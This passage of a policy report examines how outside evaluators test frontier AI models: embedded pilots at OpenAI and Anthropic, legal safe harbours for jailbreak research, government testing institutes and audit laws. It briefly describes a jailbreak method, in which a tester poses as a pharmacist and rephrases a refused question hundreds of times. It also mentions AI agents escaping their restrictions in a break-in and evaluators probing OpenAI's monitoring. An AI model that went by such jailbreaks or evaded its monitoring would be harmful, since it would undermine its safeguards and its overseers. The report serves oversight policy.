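- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

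The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the public benefit of having evaluators inside the company. If OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model and badly on a newer internal one, the public report could cover only the good result. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The committee could therefore act on a problem that the public never hears about in detail.

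METR expects to do two assessments. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. The other is a further test of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement to do it.

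Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six METR employees; SecureBio and Accenture have less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
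| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Encouraged | Apollo has pre-approved contacts and must ask about others |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Pay | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce and METR take none |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, as announced; any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential or non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
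| Time before publication | METR published its October assessment on 5 November | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots expire, and OpenAI must agree to any new ones |

Delays can be reasonable. If an evaluator finds a security hole, the company should have a chance to close it before attackers read about it. But Transluce's pilot will run until about the middle of January 2027, and after even a short delay, its report could describe models OpenAI has already replaced.

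### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like" access. Transluce states that its own access "is not comparable" to that. Because Transluce has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, its statement is stronger evidence than the many complaints from outsiders.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four really seemed free to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thought these limits would hurt the assessments, because employees point out what outsiders have missed.

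OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Before the pilot, OpenAI had hosted evaluators only for short visits, so there was a case for starting small. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a possible retreat from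 Altman's stronger promise to the weaker one in the Accord, and hopes he is wrong.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

By the time OpenAI announced its programme, its staff had a new reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

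The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* explains what each of them did. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on the investigation and had been a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

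They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", and that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on outside experts. They feared that their sudden dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed. The letter also said that when Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

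OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

The link to METR rests mainly on Korbak's word. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of the way he had communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He replied that talking to METR *was* his job. Chan reported that OpenAI's public statement did not say what information the researchers had shared or with whom. Korbak may have passed on something he shouldn't have while doing his job, or OpenAI may have punished him for being too open with an evaluator it had invited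 in. Outsiders can't tell which from what the two sides have published, and Korbak's account doesn't explain why Wang lost her job.

Embedded evaluators can be harmed even if OpenAI was right to dismiss METR's main contact over his communication with METR. Employees who see that dismissal may decide to answer only what they are asked. Apollo's list of approved contacts could help, since an employee on it at least knows that OpenAI has allowed the conversation. But an employee with something embarrassing to report may not be on the list, and asking to be added would draw attention to her.

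### The Forum's conditions

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedded assessments. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Transluce's chief executive and a METR employee also signed, and their organisations stood to gain from better terms.

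| What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | METR reaches its own conclusions | Transluce has editorial control, apart from two restrictions |
| Several evaluators, free to disagree in public | Three so far, but only METR has employee-like access | Four, mostly on different subjects |
| Openness about methods and terms; limited redaction; direct contact with the board | METR can criticise redactions, which have been extensive | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits; Transluce can go to the oversight committee |
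| Protection from retaliation, with secure funding | No veto, but Anthropic can end METR's access | A route for appeals, but OpenAI controls future access |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | Close to it for METR | No, by Transluce's own account |

The condition on redaction is stricter than the table shows. The Forum would let a company remove information only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, public safety and the privacy of individuals and customers, and only through a time-limited process. Anthropic's wish to avoid helping competitors probably counts as protecting intellectual property. So the Forum's wording might not have prevented the heavy redactions in METR's November report, unless METR could have challenged whether each redaction protected a critical interest.

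The Forum's rule against other significant business with frontier developers could also exclude some of the evaluators the companies chose. Accenture is a large commercial consultancy, so it would need to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic. Goodfire would have to explain how an assessment written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers differs from a service to a customer.

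### GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues go further than the Forum on how embedded assessments should run. They want assessments to be continuous, because an internal system that passed a test in March may be quite different by June. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators should get any relevant information they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

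The paper also proposes that companies respond to the reports. A senior employee would take formal responsibility for the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

Amodei's promise of ongoing access matches the first of these recommendations, and METR's early reports suggest that quarterly publication is possible. OpenAI's short pilots are far from continuous assessment. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews, with further investigations after incidents, while continuous ones aren't feasible, but they don't consider the two equivalent. OpenAI does better on escalation, since Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns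 with the committee directly.

OpenAI's assessors also cover much of the minimum the paper recommends. METR will examine monitoring, and METR, Apollo and Transluce will all study whether models behave as OpenAI intends. None of the four assessments focuses mainly on the remaining subject, the permissions and security controls on AI agents inside the company, even though the Hugging Face break-in began with agents escaping their restrictions.

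### Retaliation and continued funding

The Forum's fourth condition is that evaluators who publish something the company dislikes should have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding arrangements that make them confident they will still have money. An embedded evaluator has signed an agreement with the company, so the company could sue the evaluator for breaking confidentiality even if its real complaint was about the findings. A safe harbour for researchers who have no contract with a company raises different legal problems.

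Neither company's announced terms do much to protect evaluators from retaliation. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes and conflicts of interest but have no separate heading for retaliation. Transluce's list of terms contains no promise about lawsuits or future access. METR has some protection because Anthropic has agreed in advance to let it criticise the company's redactions.

Losing an AI company's money would hurt some evaluators more than others. METR, which takes no cash from AI companies, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep paying its staff for a long time if Anthropic or OpenAI shut it out. Apollo Research, which generally charges the organisations it works for, would have more to lose if a client stopped hiring it.

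A hypothetical evaluator spends $6 million a year and gets $2 million of it from the developer it is assessing. It publishes a harsh report, and the developer doesn't renew the contract. The evaluator now has to find a third of its budget elsewhere or lay off perhaps a third of its staff. If the developer had paid three years' fees in advance, with no right to a refund because of the findings, the evaluator would have time to replace the income. But the developer could still deny the evaluator access to the next model.

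Money therefore solves only part of the problem. Meta's Indian fact-checking partners could lose their contracts at a month's notice, but they could still check any public post without them. If METR loses its laptops at Anthropic, it can't continue the same work from its own office. A long notice period would help, since an evaluator that had angered the company could at least finish its next report before leaving.

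## Legal threats and government pressure on AI evaluators

METR's staff at Anthropic work under an agreement that sets out what they may do, but most people who test AI models have only an ordinary customer account. If their tests break the customer terms, the developer can close the account and might be able to sue. Account closures are the best-documented harm so far. In the United States, political pressure has fallen mainly on the government's own AI testers.

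### How customer terms reach a researcher

Suppose the Indian fact-checker that wanted to test a chatbot's medical advice in Telugu does so through an ordinary paid account. The chatbot refuses a question about combining two dangerous drugs. A reporter rewords the question, claims to be a pharmacist and tries again several hundred times. Testers call this jailbreaking, and it shows how easily a model's safeguards fail. The developer's software would have trouble distinguishing the reporter from a customer who wants to poison somebody.

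*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer's terms of service make its usage policy, the list of things customers may not do, binding. If someone breaks the policy, the developer can close their account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and can also take legal action. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited jailbreaking and much other safety testing.

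Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted work. Lawyers can argue over whether a cleverly worded question does either, but a researcher has to pay for a defence before a judge decides. Zubair had the same problem in India's criminal courts.

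The evidence for account suspensions is much firmer than that for lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing it most often. The artist Reid Southen helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when the company has blocked the old credit card and email address. Midjourney also added to its terms that if customers knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

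Southen, whom Midjourney suspended, co-wrote the paper, so this account is partly his own. The paper gives few details of the other suspensions, to protect the researchers' anonymity, and outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. It also draws on informal conversations with colleagues, which left out anyone the terms had already scared off. The evidence shows that four companies suspended researchers, but not how often.

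Longpre and colleagues draw their evidence about lawsuits mostly from the experiences of computer security and social media researchers. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's response to the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper wasn't a safety evaluator, but a researcher who had used similar methods would have reason to worry.

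Evaluators can avoid suspension by testing a model that anyone can download. Researchers often chose Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines, without an account that Meta could close. This is about as close as an AI evaluator gets to a fact-checker's freedom to examine a public speech. But the results apply only to the downloaded model, and the public may mostly be using another one.

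### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises, because a company that agrees not to sue can still close the account.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which would remove the main ground for a claim under that law. It would also waive any conflicting terms for that research only. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

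The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, give them a transparent way to appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

| What may happen to the researcher | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
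|---|---|---|
| The developer closes the account | No help | Appeal and reinstatement |
| The developer sues | A promise not to | No help |
| Someone else sues | The developer confirms the researcher's good faith | No help |
| Prosecutors bring charges | No guarantee | No help |
| The developer refuses access to an unreleased model | No help | No help |

The fourth row matters because a company's promises do not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but the policy was written for people who look for security flaws. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it produces them. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to issue guidance for such tests and, where appropriate, to provide safe harbours themselves.

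As the last row shows, the proposal covers only models already on sale, so it would help the Telugu reporter but do little for METR's work on unreleased models.

### The worry about impostors

Developers have a good reason to ban jailbreaks. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can also claim to be a researcher, and if a company accepted every such claim, anyone willing to lie could get around its safeguards.

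Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour should depend on what researchers do rather than who they say they are. Researchers would have to test only the permitted systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across another person's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. Research that was already illegal would get no protection. If a dispute arose later, the researcher would have to show that they had followed the rules.

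This works well against lawsuits, since a court can look at the evidence later and a poisoner posing as a researcher would fail the test. It works less well for protecting accounts, because by the time anyone reviews his conduct he may already have the instructions, and closing his account will not take them back. The paper acknowledges that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour.

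One of its solutions is to let universities, charities or public bodies vet researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys from the developer and would answer for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Outside vetting would also reduce favouritism. According to the paper, researchers said that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes.

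But the vetting institutions would then have some of the power that the IFCN has over fact-checkers. The paper acknowledges that a developer could also choose only a few friendly universities to do the vetting. It suggests starting with NAIRR, an American research programme, and adding trusted academic organisations abroad. A newsroom in Hyderabad would still have to find such an organisation willing to vouch for it.

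In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide, at their "final and sole discretion", whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A developer that rules on the good faith of its critics is judging a dispute in which it has an interest, as India's official fact-check unit would have done. Longpre and colleagues consider this discretion the most important thing to change.

### What developers have adopted

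OpenAI made the clearest early change. After seeing a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbour from security research to "academic model safety research", although the authors thought the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. Google, Anthropic and Meta also had programmes that rewarded people for reporting security flaws, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins.

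More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. The brief relies on the 2024 review, so it does not show whether protections had changed since then. The brief also notes that many AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but kept that promise unevenly.

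*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, widened the argument. According to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free expression, the paper found that many researchers never report the flaws they discover, and that others tell only one developer even when the flaw affects several companies' models.

A researcher who finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards on five companies' chatbots may have to report it to each company separately, under five different policies, and one company may suspend her for finding the flaw. The 2025 paper proposes a central system that would pass a report to everyone affected. It also recommends that developers be required to offer safe harbours, and that governments favour AI systems tested by outsiders when buying software. The prospect of a large government contract might persuade a developer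 that had ignored an open letter.

In 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor framework. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers whom others sue. They can also show a banner on their HackerOne profiles. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", so industry had to act first.

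CyberScoop did not name any AI developer that had adopted the framework, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its questions. It reported that both companies tightly controlled their own programmes. OpenAI chooses the members of its network of outside testers and commissions their work, which takes as little as five to ten hours a year for some. Anthropic's policy allows security research whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and only the steps needed to prove that the flaw exists.

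That condition works better for finding security holes than for evaluating a chatbot. One dangerous answer proves that a chatbot can fail, but the Telugu reporter has to keep asking after the first failure to learn whether it fails once in 1,000 attempts or 200 times. That is more than the policy's minimum. Anthropic also wants researchers to coordinate with it before they publish, though it says it supports their right to publish and is concerned only with timing.

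By late 2026 the idea had a model text, a banner and partial adoption by OpenAI, but outside researchers still had to read each developer's terms to find out what was safe.

### The renamed government institutes

Government institutes also test AI models, and they can get access that ordinary researchers cannot. The US institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first jailbreaking it.

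The institute has had three names in three years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Biden administration sets up the AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By May 2026 | A new director, Collin Burns, loses the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
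| June 2026 | An executive order calls for a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of frontier models |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises the framework but does not publish it |
| By November 2026 | The institute has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The first name change had a political purpose. Tom's Hardware reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the centre kept testing models for much the same dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The second name change probably follows from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

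The White House's change in attitude mattered more than the names. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp departure from the White House's earlier policy of putting rapid innovation first to beat China. The centre therefore gained work and influence in 2026 from political direction, which a later White House could reverse just as quickly.

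Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was removed after four days, which shows how little protection the centre's director has. In November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff were also asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If an official wanted to soften or delay a finding, an informal conversation would leave less of a record than a written order, though the request does not show that the White House changed a test result.

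The centre also depends on the companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that the centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. She accepts that its security tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry. Developers can stop sharing their models and the White House can replace the director, so the centre would take a risk by publishing a report that displeased both.

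CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what developers have agreed to or whether the testers may publish what they find, which makes the centre's position harder to judge.

Britain similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name does not prove that ministers interfere with results, but it came with a decision about what the institute would study. The institute also supports METR, a private evaluator, so a change in the institute's priorities or budget could affect METR too.

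### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outsider to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

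Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the third layer as saying that a company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor or evaluator would assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and the findings would go to the board committee. Neither of these two layers, as quoted, includes a duty to publish.

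The accord does not bind anyone. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate enforceable security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" just once, to promise regular meetings about standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

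It also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not settle who is qualified to assess a company or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and might benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. The signatories can define independence as they like. Anthropic, for example, holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

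In early December the six companies agreed on dates with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

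The order of these dates is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has any standards to audit against. The company would also write those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company had met a very low standard. The audits have no completion date, and a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract and letting the work begin in the spring.

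The word "hire" may also put evaluators that refuse developers' money at a disadvantage. METR and Transluce take no payment for their work inside OpenAI, which has presented that programme as part of its commitments under the accord. Such evaluators can take part if the White House accepts unpaid assessments, but if it expects a paid auditor, the deadline will favour commercial firms.

### Private evaluators and the state

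The American government's documented pressure was on its own employees, while the documented action against private testers came from companies. Neither resembles the police cases against Zubair. A subpoena or an investigation of an evaluator might not become public, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that evaluators are safe. Still, without such a case, the comparison with South Asian fact-checkers has much less support on legal threats than on funding.

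In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas came from a company and concerned the groups' campaigning and funding, not tests of its models, so they should not be treated as evidence of government pressure or legal threats against evaluators. Some White House officials also distrust the established safety evaluators, but distrust is much less serious than prosecution.

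American prosecutors have a new reason to look at people who misuse AI. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the June executive order tells agencies to prioritize crimes such as AI-assisted hacking. Although the order targets criminals, an evaluator who gets a model to break into a practice network produces records that look much like a criminal's, and would have to rely on prosecutors to see the difference.

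Evaluators in South Asia could face action from both AI developers and governments. If the Telugu reporter asked the chatbot about a religious dispute and published screenshots of its worst answers, the American developer might close her account for breaking its terms. Indian police could also open a case over the screenshots, as they did over Zubair's clips of a priest's speech. A safe harbour from the developer would help her keep her account but would not protect her from a police case.

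## Laws and pooled funds to pay AI evaluators

Companies that signed the White House accord can ignore it without penalty, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year. California will designate evaluators but won't require anyone to hire them. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code agree to external evaluations. Illinois, California and the EU all let the company choose its evaluator. Some researchers would prefer a pooled fund that companies pay into and a separate administrator spends.

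### The rules in Illinois, California and the EU

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an assessment? | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large enough | No | Yes, if it has signed the Code, with two exemptions |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may | The developer may, at market rates | Probably the developer |
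| What counts as independent? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on the result | The evaluator doesn't depend on the company's operations or management, the company doesn't control its conclusions, and pay doesn't depend on the result | The evaluator is external and qualified |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report, both published by the developer | No duty to publish assessments | Developers report to the EU's AI Office, under confidentiality rules |

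SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audit for companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The state House passed it 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

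The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any deviation from the company's own safety framework, such as skipping a test the framework required before a release. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can first redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

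The company also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit rules entitle neither to the original, so officials who doubted a redaction would have to get the full text some other way. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would handle this better by letting officials inspect the unredacted report on request. It would also have the evaluator, not the company, publish the summary.

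The Illinois audit is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including that it follow its own safety framework, which is easier to do if the company writes a vague one. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in Telugu to one family at a time would fall outside that definition. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and only the attorney general can enforce them.

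California's law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to use one. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence, but it need not publish its findings on individual companies.

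A developer might still hire an IVO because an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, though it doesn't decide the case. Under an early draft of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions. That would have made certificates valuable, but also given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

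Connecticut is piloting something similar on a smaller scale, with up to five independent verification organizations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the pilot with seven other enacted or proposed American measures.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they expected the strictest duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Any of these companies that sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe" to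 one that already complies or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator could excuse a company that hasn't looked hard. The European think tank interface proposed requiring companies to search for four weeks before claiming the exemption. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, though signatories are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

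The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require the largest developers to undergo assessments by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. An IVO would have to show its independence from the AI industry and report its sources of funding. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced.

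### Why the assessed company shouldn't choose

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this gave agencies a reason to grade generously. If one agency didn't give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to another, and the strict agency lost the fee. Investors relied on the grades, and when house prices fell, the securities' value and ratings collapsed.

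The government had officially designated these agencies. California's law could have the same weakness, because the state will decide which evaluators qualify as IVOs, but a developer can still choose the one it expects to be most lenient.

Illinois and California both forbid making an evaluator's pay depend on its results. But a developer can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, as it can under Apollo Research's similar rule. The resulting pressure to be lenient may be stronger than it was on the rating agencies, because there are few frontier developers and an evaluator that loses one cannot easily replace it.

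An auditor's other business with the company it audits can be just as harmful. Tech Policy Press notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. The Illinois Act bans a "financial interest" between developer and auditor but doesn't define the term, so it isn't clear whether a consulting contract would count.

Brundage and colleagues propose a set of independence rules that would help even while companies still choose and pay:

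- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold.
- Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting.
- People who move between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period.
- Contracts should have standard terms, so that a company can't shop for an evaluator that accepts worse ones.
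- No single client should supply a "material" share of the firm's revenue. Other professions usually set the limit at 10% or 15%.

The revenue limit would be hard to meet. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. They also suggest that, if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of the few available experts, someone who recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it.

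Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would have to follow these rules, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That makes their call for stricter limits more credible, though these organisations would also gain from a larger market for audits. The paper doesn't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but it calls for progress toward one by the end of 2026. Under the White House timetable, the six companies are instead due to hire auditors themselves by the same date.

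### How a compulsory pooled fund would work

The most detailed alternative comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who published their paper in November 2026. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would receive the money they want companies to pay. In their scheme, a developer preparing a new model for release would go through these steps:

1. **Fee.** A law makes the developer pay in advance. The fee rises with the work its models are likely to require, on a sliding scale so that smaller companies pay less. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
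2. **Administrator.** A separately governed fund administrator collects the money. It sits within the body that designates and oversees IVOs, but it has no say in designation. Neither developers nor IVOs help to govern it, and an outside auditor checks its accounts every year.
3. **Assignment.** Designated IVOs bid by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids that fall short on expertise or security, and only then compares prices. The developer can object to the chosen IVO if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
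4. **Payment by milestone.** The administrator pays when the IVO finishes collecting data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits its final assessment. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more faults. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings, so it can't easily reward the ones it likes.
5. **Protected reserve.** The fund keeps some money for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether the developer has fixed a problem. Documented evidence of risk releases this money, and neither the developers nor the original IVO can block it.

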